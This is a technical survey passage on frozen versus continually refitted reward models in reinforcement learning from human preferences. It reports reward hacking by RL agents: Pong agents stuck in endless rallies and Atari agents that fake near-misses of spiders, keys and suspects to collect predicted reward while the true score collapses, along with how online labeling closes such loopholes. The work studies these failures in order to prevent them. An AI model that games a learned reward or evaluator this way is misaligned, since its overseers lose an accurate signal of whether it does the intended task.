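# Frozen and continually retrained reward models in reinforcement learning from human preferences

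## How a reward model is learned from comparisons, and what freezing it means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen or the joint angles of a robot, and takes an action. In the standard setting, the environment then returns a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the policy, which in modern systems is usually a neural network.

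Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A person can recognise good work on sight but would struggle to express that judgment as a formula over a robot's sensor readings. The paper's solution is to learn the reward from comparisons. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from many of these preference labels to predict how good each moment of behaviour is, and the agent trains on those predictions.

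Developers can fit the reward model once and then leave it unchanged, which makes it a frozen reward model. With online labeling, they instead collect labels on the agent's current behaviour throughout training and keep refitting the model. Freezing costs less because labelers don't have to stay available, and it gives the agent a fixed reward function to optimize. But the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so a frozen model ends up scoring behaviour that no labeler has seen.

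### Testing on tasks with a known score

Much of the evidence comes from two families of tasks. The first is a set of Atari console games run in an emulator: Pong, where two bats hit a ball; Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks; and Seaquest, where a submarine shoots fish and picks up divers. The agent sees the last few screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and chooses joystick moves. The second is a set of robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper is a single jointed leg, Walker has two legs, Ant has four, and Half-Cheetah is a flat two-legged runner. For most of them, the task is to move forward without falling over.

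Researchers use these tasks because all of them already have a known score, called the true reward, that can be used to grade the result. They hide the score from the agent, train it on preference labels alone, and then check how many points it makes. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, gave a further reason: a program that reads the score can stand in for the human labeler, so experiments run much faster.

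To hide the reward from the agent, Christiano and colleagues painted the score area of the Atari screen black and, in the racing game Enduro, covered the speedometer. They also removed the signal that an episode had ended, because if episodes end whenever the robot falls over, the agent can learn that falling is bad without any labels.

This design limits the benchmark to tasks for which someone could write a reward, so Christiano and colleagues also taught some behaviours that had no written reward. They used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to train Hopper to do repeated backflips, and judged the result by eye.

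### The training loop

The 2017 method keeps two networks, the policy and the reward model, and runs three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts in the environment under its current policy. The reward model gives each moment a predicted reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the sum of those predictions.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips out of this behaviour and sends them to a labeler. Each clip lasts one to two seconds; on Atari it is 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The labeler picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers that the two cannot be compared, in which case the system discards the pair.
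3. The system refits the reward model to the labels collected so far, and the updated model goes back to the first process.

To start the loop, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons of clips from an untrained policy, 500 on Atari and a quarter of the total budget on the robots. On Atari they also fitted the reward model to these labels before the policy began to learn, because an agent that trains on an untrained reward model can learn bad behavior that it never unlearns. After this first batch, they asked for labels at a decreasing rate.

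A changing reward causes problems for some learning algorithms. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, which handle a changing reward fairly well but need a great deal of experience. Algorithms that reuse stored experience need less, but their stored rewards become outdated each time the reward model is refit. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) solved this by recomputing the reward of all past experience whenever the model changed, and found that this stabilised learning.

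Ibarz and colleagues divided a full run of the loop into 500 rounds of 100,000 agent steps and kept the reward model fixed within each round. When people did the labeling, new labels arrived about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. Online labeling is therefore a matter of degree. Even an "online" agent trains on a fixed reward model for long stretches, though its model, unlike a frozen one, continues to be corrected.

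### From comparisons to rewards

A label says only which clip is better, while the agent needs a number for every moment. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. Write R(A) for the predicted reward summed over all the moments of clip A. The predicted probability that a labeler prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

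If two clips have summed predicted rewards of 2 and 1, the formula gives a probability of e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73, that a person prefers the first. Only the difference between the sums matters, so 102 and 101 would give the same result. Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings predicts how often the higher-rated one wins.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network until these probabilities agree with the labels as well as possible. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labeled pairs:

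$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

Here the label μ is (1, 0) if the labeler chose A, (0, 1) if they chose B, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the label is A and 1.31 if it is B. A label for B therefore changes the network more, lowering its predictions for A's moments and raising those for B's. The loss for a tie is 0.81, which the network can reduce to a minimum of 0.69 by giving both clips the same sum. A single label doesn't show which of the 25 moments in a clip made it better. The network can learn that only from many comparisons in which the same kinds of moment appear alongside different ones.

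People sometimes press the wrong key even when the difference is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues fit the model on the assumption that one answer in ten is random. They replace P with 0.9P + 0.05. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95, which limits how much one mistaken label can affect the model.

This scheme has two weaknesses. First, a comparison records which clip is preferred but not by how much. As Ibarz and colleagues noted, 10 points against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. Second, the formula assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward. They may instead judge how close the agent's choices come to the best available ones, and mark down a missed opportunity even if the agent scored points. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared the two assumptions on synthetic preferences. The one based on regret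 (the shortfall from the best possible behaviour) led to near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size. The experiments discussed below still use summed reward or close variants of it.

### Human and synthetic labelers

The people in the 2017 experiments were mostly contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm. They read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and for Atari they first played the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to judge only what they could see in the clip. They took three to five seconds on average to answer, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

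A synthetic labeler is a program that adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the one with the larger total. It is instant and free, and its choices always match the score that researchers later use for grading, which makes failures easier to trace. When a person labels the clips, a low score may only mean that the person wanted something else. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, Ibarz and colleagues found that their human labeler penalized deaths, which the game score does not.

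Perfect answers are also unrealistic. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, includes synthetic labelers with human-like faults. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another chooses at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it often picks the worse clip when the two are close. Others skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good, call near-equal clips a tie, or give more weight to the end of a clip than its beginning. Skipping pairs and calling ties did little damage and sometimes helped, but wrong answers often hurt performance badly. Wrong answers are also common in practice. Ibarz and colleagues measured error rates of 5 to 10% in their human labels.

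None of these programs simulates a labeler whose standards change. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined ratings that 50 people gave while watching agents learn, and found that similar behavior received very different scores within one session. They suggest that people reward an agent for trying early on and later expect it to succeed. If so, labels from different stages of a run may contradict each other, a problem for online labeling that experiments with synthetic labelers cannot reveal. However, the ratings were numbers on a scale, and choices between two clips may be less affected by this drift.

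### Distribution shift

Labels constrain a reward model only in the region they cover, which is small. Elsewhere, the agent trains on the model's extrapolation. Ibarz and colleagues used at most 6,800 comparisons, each between two clips of 25 steps, so the labels covered at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or less than 1%.

That works well enough while the agent behaves roughly as it did in the labeled clips, but training changes its behavior. A Pong agent that misses every ball at first will later return most of them and enter long rallies that no early clip contained. This change in the states the agent visits is called distribution shift.

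*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied the problem in a small world of two rooms joined by a doorway, with a true reward for staying in the inner room. An agent that learns this task soon stops entering the outer room, so few labeled clips show it. The labels therefore leave the predicted reward there "largely unconstrained", and the reward networks gave some outer states unwarranted high values.

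Scattered errors like these matter because training pushes the policy towards whatever has the highest predicted reward. They would have little effect on an agent that moved at random. Suppose a model correctly values 999 of 1,000 states, and the best of those 999 is worth 1, but it gives the remaining state, which is bad, a value of 5. Its average error is tiny, but an agent that can reach the bad state and stay there will end up in it, and a better training algorithm will get it there sooner. The predicted reward then rises while the true reward stalls or falls. This is usually called exploitation or reward hacking.

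Underestimates do less noticeable damage. If the reward model undervalues a good state, the agent avoids it and scores lower than it could. Online labeling corrects overestimates much better than underestimates. When the agent goes to an overvalued state, the labeler sees clips of the bad behaviour, and the next refit lowers the prediction. An undervalued state seldom appears in any clip, so the error can persist for a long time.

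It is tempting to think that enough labels at the start would solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed why they may not. Their subject is language models, where the "behaviour" is a written answer, but the argument is general. Call the starting policy π₁ and a later one πᵢ. Let θ° be the reward model that best fits preferences over π₁'s behaviour, and θ* the one that best fits preferences over πᵢ's. By definition, on the later policy's behaviour,

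$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)$$

where L is the expected loss. More labels on the starting policy bring the fitted model closer to θ°, and the gap to θ* remains however many there are. The argument assumes that the network cannot represent the labelers' preferences exactly, so that a good fit in one region costs accuracy in another. That is a safe assumption for human preferences. It is less obviously true of a simple robot task, where the true reward is a short formula. There the trouble is more likely to be plain lack of coverage.

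Ackermann and colleagues illustrated the effect with a task in which the agent makes a single decision, choosing a point in two dimensions. The first reward model was accurate near the starting policy's choices but inaccurate further out, and the agent stopped improving early. When they refitted the model to the same labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy was likely to produce, the agent did better. However, their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so the method suits a language model that starts out competent better than a game-playing agent whose first clips show almost no skilled play.

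Distribution shift does not always make a frozen reward model fail. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a language-model judge once, on answers from four other models, then froze it and trained a small language model on its verdicts for 100 steps. An answer key made it possible to check all 25,600 answers in each run. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, with no sign of exploitation. The runs were short, and a judge that already has broad knowledge of language differs greatly from a small network that learns a video game from a few thousand clips. Still, the result shows that moving away from the labeled data causes failure only if the reward model's predictions are also wrong about the agent's new behavior.

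### Three arrangements called "frozen"

Researchers call a reward model "frozen" in three situations. Each exposes the model to a different shift and has been studied in different experiments, so a failure in one is weak evidence of how often reward models fail in the others.

In the simplest arrangement, labelers compare clips only at the start. Developers fit the reward model to comparisons of the untrained policy's behaviour, then keep it fixed while the agent trains. The reward model therefore has to extrapolate from clumsy play to skilled play. Christiano and colleagues tested this in 2017 as one of several variations on their method, with synthetic labels, and it did poorly. Developers usually train language models in a similar way, but the reward model has less extrapolating to do. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, the starting policy has already learned from example answers,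 and a penalty keeps the trained policy close to it. Even so, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the need for labels on outputs from the model being trained as one of two main challenges with preference data.

Developers can also reuse a finished reward model. They take the model from a full run with online labeling, so it has labels from every stage of one agent's progress, then freeze it and train a new agent on it from scratch. If they score the new agent on the true reward, this is a relearning test. The new agent may take a different route through the task and reach states the first agent never visited. Because the reward model is frozen, a loophole that the next refit would have closed for the first agent also stays open for the whole run. The evidence comes from nine Atari games tested by Ibarz and colleagues and from smaller, more controlled experiments by McKinney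 and colleagues. A failure matters less to developers who need only a passable policy for the same environment, since, as McKinney and colleagues concede, they can keep the first agent and discard the reward model.

Finally, labeling may stop partway through a run, usually because the label budget has run out, while the same agent keeps training. This should be the mildest of the three arrangements, since the labels track the agent's behaviour until they stop, and only later learning can take it beyond what they cover. It also has the least direct evidence. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with a fixed number of labels and marked the last labeling step on their learning curves. On some tasks with four-legged robots, the agent at first learned faster than one trained on the true reward, then stagnated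 after the labels ended. When they kept labeling throughout, it often learned faster than the true-reward agent. Those runs also used more labels in total, so they do not isolate the effect of stopping.

Ji and Chen planned from the outset to have human raters watch for only five or ten minutes, depending on the task, and to use a reward model for the rest of training. With judgments pooled from 50 raters, agents in the more complex tasks outperformed agents trained on a reward that experts had designed by hand. An agent can thus learn a lot from a reward model frozen partway through training, at least when the model draws on many people's judgments rather than one person's.

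## What happened when all labels were collected at the start

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues ran an ablation of their method, removing one component at a time and repeating the training to see how much each contributed. In one variant they removed online labeling and gathered every comparison at the beginning of training.

The tasks came from two benchmark sets. The eight robotics tasks were Hopper, Walker, Half-Cheetah, Ant, Swimmer, Reacher (an arm that moves its tip to a target) and two in which a cart balances a single or double pendulum. The seven Atari games were Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Enduro, BeamRider, Qbert and SpaceInvaders. A synthetic labeler answered all the comparisons, 700 per run on the robotics tasks and about 5,500 per run on Atari. The published curves average five runs for each robotics task and three for every game but one.

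Five other variants changed something else:

- Random pairs of clips replaced pairs on which several reward models disagreed. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement had made the results worse.
- A single reward model replaced the average of several, again with random pairs.
- The reward model trained without its penalty on large network weights, which helps to stop a network from memorising its labels.
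- On the robots only, labelers compared single frames. Matching the usual results this way would have taken significantly more comparisons.
- The reward model learned from the true total reward of each clip instead of from comparisons. This worked much less well on the robots, where the size of the reward varies widely. On Atari, where only the sign of the reward counted, neither approach was consistently better.

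Christiano and colleagues singled out the early-labels variant for its poor performance, which they blamed on distribution shift. They wrote that this shift means "the predictor captures only part of the true reward", and that an agent that maximises this part can behave bizarrely. They published the results as learning curves, and the text describes only the Pong failure in any detail.

With online labeling, 700 labels were enough to nearly match agents trained on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. The ablation also used 700 labels, so a shortage of labels was not the problem. It collected all of them at the start, including the 525 that would otherwise have arrived as the agent improved.

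### Endless rallies in Pong

A Pong player wins a point when the ball passes the opponent's bat and loses one when it passes their own. With labels collected only at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots over and over.

The early clips help explain this. An untrained agent moves its bat at random and misses almost every ball. Some of its 1.7-second clips show a lost point, many show only the ball in flight, and hardly any show a point won. The synthetic labeler prefers an uneventful clip to one with a lost point, and labels two uneventful clips a tie. A reward model can learn from these labels that losing a point is bad, but it has almost no examples from which to learn that winning one is good.

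Suppose, for example, that the reward model has learned from the early clips only to predict a reward of −1 for each conceded point and 0 for everything else.

| Policy | Points won | Points lost | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained play | 0 | 21 | −21 | −21 |
| Endless rally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winning play | 21 | 10 | −10 | +11 |
| Flawless play | 21 | 0 | 0 | +21 |

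The frozen reward model predicts the correct reward for untrained play and for an endless rally. While the agent learns to return the ball, its predicted and true rewards both rise by 21 points. The error appears only when the agent could start to win. A winning game with ten lost points has a predicted reward of −10, which is lower than the 0 predicted for an endless rally. Even a flawless game has a predicted reward of only 0. Trying a winning shot that risks a miss can therefore lower the predicted reward but never raise it.

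Online labeling can correct this. Eventually one of the agent's returns gets past the opponent, and the labeler prefers that clip to an uneventful one. The current model assigns both clips a reward of 0, so it gives the label a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69. Refitting the model to raise the value of a won point to 1 increases the probability to 0.73 and reduces the loss to 0.31. The winning game then has a predicted reward of 21 − 10 = +11, so the rally is no longer the best option.

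New labels on the agent's current behaviour can fix the problem only if they arrive while that behaviour is still varied and the agent still scores occasionally. Once the agent has settled into a loop that repeats the same exchange, no clip contains a won point, and a synthetic labeler would label every new pair a tie.

The reward model may also have rewarded rallies for their own sake. Matthew Rahtz, a programmer who reproduced the main method, notes in his code repository, *learning from human preferences*, that the rewards predicted for a Pong agent seem to include a small positive reward each time the agent hits the ball. His reward model had online labels, but early labels could plausibly teach the same thing, because a clip with a hit is less likely to contain a lost point. If each hit were worth 0.05, again an invented number, a rally of 200 hits would have a predicted reward of +10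 and a true reward of 0. Such a model overvalues rallying, which is exploitation in the usual sense, whereas the model in the table above only undervalues winning. The behaviour that Christiano and colleagues describe fits both explanations.

### The other games and the robots

Pong is an extreme case because an untrained player loses almost every point. Judging by their rules, several other games probably have a milder problem. A random player will hit some enemy ships and get shot in SpaceInvaders or BeamRider, and will change the colour of some blocks and jump off the edge in Qbert. Early clips of these games therefore contain both good and bad events. However, they don't show the later levels, where the reward model has to recognise the same events on a screen that may look different.

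The comparison in Enduro can provide little evidence either way. Even the full method struggled with synthetic labels, because an agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car. Clips from either stage of training would therefore contain few of the events that the synthetic labeler rewards.

The robots have simpler true rewards, which are quadratic functions of the quantities the agent observes. An untrained robot also already produces some of the relevant variation. A twitching Half-Cheetah moves a little forwards and a little backwards, so comparisons of its clips can teach the reward model that forwards is better. Reacher's arm swings closer to the target and further away. Collecting all the labels at the start should do the least harm in tasks like Reacher, where random movement passes through many of the states that matter later.

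The reward model's form affects whether it can use such clips. Suppose the early clips show speeds between −0.5 and 0.5 metres per second, and the trained robot will run at 5. A straight line fitted to the slow clips also ranks the fast ones correctly. A flexible neural network may not, because no label constrains its prediction at 5. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that a simpler way of learning the reward would have been enough for the robot tasks alone. They chose a network with two layers of 64 units so that the method would also work on tasks with more complicated rewards, such as the backflip.

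### How much weight the experiment can bear

Three runs per game is very few. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Rahtz describes rerunning a job that had already worked, in which an agent learned to move a dot to the middle of a square. Of three copies with the same settings, only one succeeded. At that success rate, three runs would all fail about 30% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3), and five runs about 13% of the time. An average can also be far from every individual result. If two Pong agents ended in endless rallies and a third won by 20 points, their average score would be 6.7, which none of them achieved.

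The reward model still explains the volleys better than bad luck does. A Pong agent that fails to learn loses 21–0, but these agents had learned to return the ball indefinitely. One would expect that skill if the reward model had learned only to penalize lost points.

The Atari comparison was also slightly unequal, because the variant with early labels had 5,000 labels instead of 5,500. That can't account for the Pong result, since 3,300 synthetic labels collected online were enough to match or come close to an agent trained on the true score. A limit on the reward model's training data could matter more. In the standard Atari setup, the model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new behaviour would carry enough weight. If that limit also applied in the ablation, the early-labels model never used all 5,000 at once. But all of those clips showed similarly clumsy play, so the other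 2,000 would have added little variety.

The synthetic labeler may have made early labels look less useful than they are. It treats two clips without points as equal, whereas a person might prefer the one in which the bat moves towards the ball. Something similar happened with the full method. In Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels outperformed one trained by the same algorithm on the true score. On Ant, human labels worked better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. People also make mistakes, which would make their labels less useful. The ablation had no human labelers, so it does not show which effect is larger.

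Language-model training usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting policy. The 2017 method had no such penalty, but one would have been little use here, because the agent started with random movement, and a policy that stays close to that cannot play Pong.

No one seems to have published an independent rerun of the ablation, but Rahtz reproduced the main method on the moving dot, on Pong with synthetic labels and on Enduro with his own labels. He reached his goals without the ensemble or the declining rate of labels, so those parts are not essential for simple tasks. His Enduro labels covered nearly every position a car could take on the track, and he could not tell how much of the success came from generalisation and how much from memorised examples. If it came mostly from memorisation, a reward model trained only on early clips would be of little use once the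 agent reached situations those clips did not cover.

### Freezing or poor coverage

The Pong experiment supports a narrower claim than Christiano and colleagues' conclusion that "in general human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning". It changed two things at once: the clips came only from the start of training, and the reward model stopped changing. In the worked example, the frozen model fails because it lacks clips in which someone scores. If the first batch had included such clips, the same frozen model could have ranked winning above rallying.

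Four kinds of run, with equal numbers of labels, would separate the two explanations:

| Source of the clips | Reward model during training | What the run would show |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | Frozen | The 2017 failure |
| All stages of several earlier runs | Frozen | Whether freezing does harm when coverage is good |
| Untrained policy, with labels released gradually | Refitted | Whether refitting helps without new behaviour |
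| Current policy | Refitted | The standard method |

If a frozen reward model trained on clips from all stages of training did as well as online labeling, poor coverage would explain the 2017 result. If it did worse, labeling the current agent's behavior would have some further value, most likely because those labels expose errors in the reward model that only this agent has found. The clips should come from several earlier agents, whereas relearning tests usually use only one. Each kind of run would need at least ten repetitions, with the individual scores published.

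*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) describes a way to collect such clips on MuJoCo tasks. An agent first trains on the task's true preferences or reward, and the system saves 500 of its trajectories, evenly spaced over the first million steps. The system draws 100,000 random comparisons from them, fits three models by the 2017 procedure, and attempts the task again with the learned models. This is practical only in an experiment, because the first agent needs the reward that the labels are meant to replace.

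Most later work assumes the 2017 conclusion is correct. *PrefPI* (2026), which steers robot policies towards unfamiliar behaviour, refits the reward models of two competing methods in every round. The paper says that a model trained only on the initial policy's trajectories could become unreliable, but presents this as a precaution and not as a finding. A review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the same warning. Most experiments on the timing of labels have not tested collecting them all at the start. Lee and colleagues, for example, halved or doubled the first batch but still spread the remaining labels over the run.

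The best recent evidence that coverage matters more than freezing comes from *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), which collected every preference before any agent had acted. Language models first wrote a short list of measurable features for the task. For pandemic policy, these might be the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the lockdown. A program then generated hypothetical outcomes by drawing a value for each feature from its plausible range, and a labeler compared them in pairs. Because the values came from the whole range, the comparisons included excellent outcomes that no untrained policy would reach.

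They tested this on pandemic regulation, insulin dosing and highway driving, with a program or a language model as the labeler. The resulting reward functions ranked 500 trajectories as well as or better than ones learned from preferences over real trajectories. The 500 trajectories were saved at different points while an agent trained on the true reward, so they included both clumsy and skilled behaviour. However, a reward function that ranks these trajectories well may still have errors that an agent could find and exploit when trained on it. The learned rewards were also weighted sums of a few features, which have much less room to extrapolate strangely than a network that takes pixels as input.

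Theoretical work points to the same conclusion. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses an algorithm that first explores the environment without any reward, then asks people to compare the trajectories it has gathered, and then fits a reward model. Because labeling and training don't alternate, people don't have to wait while the agent acts. The algorithm replaces online labeling with deliberate exploration, which an untrained Pong agent doesn't do.

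Other methods try to improve the first batch. According to *PRIMT* (2025), early random trajectories are "generally unstructured and uniformly poor", so the method adds trajectories written by a language model. Even those that fail at the task are useful, because they head towards a goal and can be compared with the random ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, also found failures useful, as the models were better calibrated when their training data included real ones. A collection of expert demonstrations would lack such failures, which is the opposite of the problem with the early Pong clips.

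Earlier training on related tasks may also make a reward model less dependent on when its labels arrive. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) trained reward models this way before asking for labels on a new task. In one comparison, the method needed only about 100 labels whatever the schedule, while PEBBLE, whose reward model had no such training, did not come close with 1,000. Freezing early can work even without training on related tasks. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, found that a model frozen after pretraining was good enough in five of seven tasks, though they had fitted it to observed rewards instead of preferences.

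Online labeling does not guarantee a good reward model. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) began with a reward model that relied on the wrong features of the task. In each of 50 rounds, the system sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, added comparisons among them and with the old data, and trained the reward model and policy further. The reward model predicted held-out preferences very accurately, but the policy still did badly on the true reward. This may be because both networks continued from their earlier state in every round, so the agent may never have abandoned the poor behaviour it had already learned. Restarting the policy after each reward model update would show whether the labels or the old policy caused the poor performance.

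## What happened when a finished reward model was frozen and reused

In the Pong failure, the frozen reward model had been trained only on clumsy play. A reward model from the end of a full run with online labeling has been trained on labels from every stage of an agent's progress, so it should guide a new agent far better. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues froze such models and used them to train new agents in nine Atari games. In six games, the new agents did no better than agents trained with online labels, but not drastically worse. In the other three, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

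### The Atari experiment

Six of the nine games had already appeared in the 2017 experiments. Ibarz and colleagues added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents find it very hard to do well in them without help. An expert game tester provided that help by recording three to nine episodes of each game, which the policy first learned to imitate. Training then followed the usual loop for 50 million steps, with 6,800 labels from a synthetic labeler.

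Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for another 50 million steps. The frozen model did not produce significantly higher scores than online training in any game, although the new agent should have benefited from having the finished model from its first step. The original agent had spent its early rounds on a reward model trained with few labels. Ibarz and colleagues found the result somewhat reassuring because it suggests that an agent loses little by learning from a reward model that keeps changing.

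In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained with online labels, plus some automatic labels that favoured the expert's clips, had averaged about 35,000, 3,000 and 52,000 points. New agents trained on the frozen reward models scored much lower. Their learning curves show the predicted reward rising while the game score falls sharply.

The published curves cover only one new agent and one frozen model per game, so three failures in nine games is a rough guide to how often this happens. But choosing the best run should have favoured the frozen models, which makes the failures harder to dismiss as bad luck.

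### Rewards for near misses

Ibarz and colleagues published videos of the failed agents. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of systems that literally satisfied an objective without achieving what its designers intended, briefly describes each one. The entries for these three games credit Jan Leike, one of Ibarz's co-authors. The list had around 60 cases when DeepMind (2020) presented it.

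| Game | Intended achievement | What the new agent did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hero | Shoot a spider | Fired shots that seemed about to hit the spider but barely missed |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Pick up a key | Made a move that seemed to lead to grabbing the key but didn't |
| Private Eye | Capture a suspect | Took actions that seemed to lead to a capture but didn't |

In each case the reward model gave reward for approaching an achievement, whether or not the agent went on to complete it. The model was prone to this mistake because it learned to estimate the reward about to follow from the last four screen images. It did not receive the agent's action as input, because adding the action had not improved performance.

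If a clip shows the explorer reaching for the key and then holding it, the reward model can assign a value of 1 either to the image of the reach or to the later image, where the key is gone. Both choices give the clip a total of 1, so both fit its label. Only a clip of a failed reach can show which is right, and an agent that has learned to grab the key seldom produces one. According to the list's entry for Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model rewarded the move too early. Ibarz and colleagues give a similar explanation. They found that the predicted rewards matched the true ones less closely over 25 steps than over longer stretches, and that in some games an agent can exploit imprecise timing.

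An agent can also get more reward by almost picking up the key than by picking it up. Picking up the key removes it from the room, so the agent collects that reward only once. If the reward model gives the same reward for reaching toward the key, an agent that reaches and withdraws every two seconds could collect it 50 times in 100 seconds, and would do best by never picking up the key.

The failures occurred in exactly the three games that Ibarz and colleagues had added for their difficulty. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none, and the synthetic labeler labels such pairs as ties. The reward model therefore had relatively few labels from which to learn which events mattered. Ibarz and colleagues do not count Hero among the games with rare points, so the rarity of points is probably not the whole explanation.

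### Why the original agent escaped

A reward model could ruin a new agent just after a successful run because the original agent had never trained on that version for long. The reward model was refit after every round, so the original agent trained on each version for only 100,000 steps. The new agent trained on a single version for 50 million steps, which gave it 500 times as long to find a fault and learn to exploit it.

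The original agent also kept what it had learned earlier. By the last rounds it already played well, so the latest reward model only had to avoid making it worse. A new agent trained with the same model depends on it at every stage, from its first moves to skilled play.

Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, gave this explanation a firmer basis. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from expert demonstrations instead of comparisons. One can describe it as a game between a policy π and a reward function f:

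$$\min_{\pi} \max_{f} \; J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f)$$

Here J(π, f) is the total reward that policy π collects under reward function f, and π_E is the expert's policy. Training updates f to increase the difference J(π_E, f) − J(π, f) and updates π to reduce it.

Older algorithms train a policy to completion each time the reward function changes. The final reward function has therefore already been through a full training run, and there is good reason to expect it to work again. Newer algorithms save time by improving the policy only a little between changes. Sapora and colleagues point out that this no longer guarantees that the final reward function can train an agent from scratch. The policy may be good because of the whole sequence of rewards it was trained on. Online labeling also alternates between short stretches of policy training and small changes to the reward, so similar reasoning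 should apply to it.

They found the failure in practice on simulated MuJoCo robots. They learned a reward function for each task from 100 expert trajectories, then trained new agents on the final version. The new Ant agent ended with a negative true reward, and the Hopper, Walker and Humanoid agents stopped improving at a mediocre level. Relearning failures therefore also occur outside Atari and without preference labels.

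### How online labels close a loophole

Ibarz and colleagues argued that online labeling catches exploitation of the reward model once it makes up a significant part of the agent's behaviour. The clips sent for labeling then include the exploitation, the labeler gives it no credit, and the next refit lowers its predicted reward. They compared this to adversarial training, in which developers improve a classifier by training it on inputs designed to fool it. Here the agent finds inputs that fool the reward model as it seeks reward.

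Even a tie can correct the error. If the reward model predicts a total reward of 1 for a clip of a near miss and 0 for an empty clip, the synthetic labeler still labels them equal, because neither contains any points. The reward model fits that label best when it predicts the same total for both clips, so refitting removes the reward for missing.

The correction depends on pairs in which one clip shows the loophole and the other doesn't. If a fraction p of clips show the loophole, a random pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when one clip in ten shows it and 50% when half do. If every clip shows the same near miss, no pair is mixed, and the labeler marks ties, just as the mistaken reward model predicts. Labels therefore work best while the loophole is common but the agent still does other things.

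Labels also arrived more slowly as these runs went on, since the published schedule works out at roughly 50 pairs per round at the start and five by the end. If one clip in ten showed a loophole, five pairs a round would give about one comparison per 100,000 steps between a clip with the loophole and a clip without it. An agent could therefore exploit an error for some time before the labels corrected it. During online training, Ibarz and colleagues did see the score fall temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. They found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback.

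This finding holds best for labels that match the true reward. When people labeled Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Ibarz and colleagues also describe "reward pits", in which people tried to encourage exploration but trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. These runs had online labels throughout, but such labels can correct a reward model only when it misjudges what the labeler wants, and here the labelers were rewarding the wrong thing.

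Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) reprinted one of the curves from the freezing test in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* as an example of an agent gaming its reward model. They recommended online feedback as a remedy, but described the supporting experiments as preliminary. They also recognised that online feedback is limited because it reacts to what the agent has already done. They wanted a reward model to be accurate about states the agent has never visited, so that it would guide the agent towards good states and away from bad ones.

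### Better agents, worse reward models

The freezing test took up about half a page of the 2018 paper. In 2023, McKinney and colleagues devoted a whole study to what makes a reward model fail when reused, using the same kind of relearning test.

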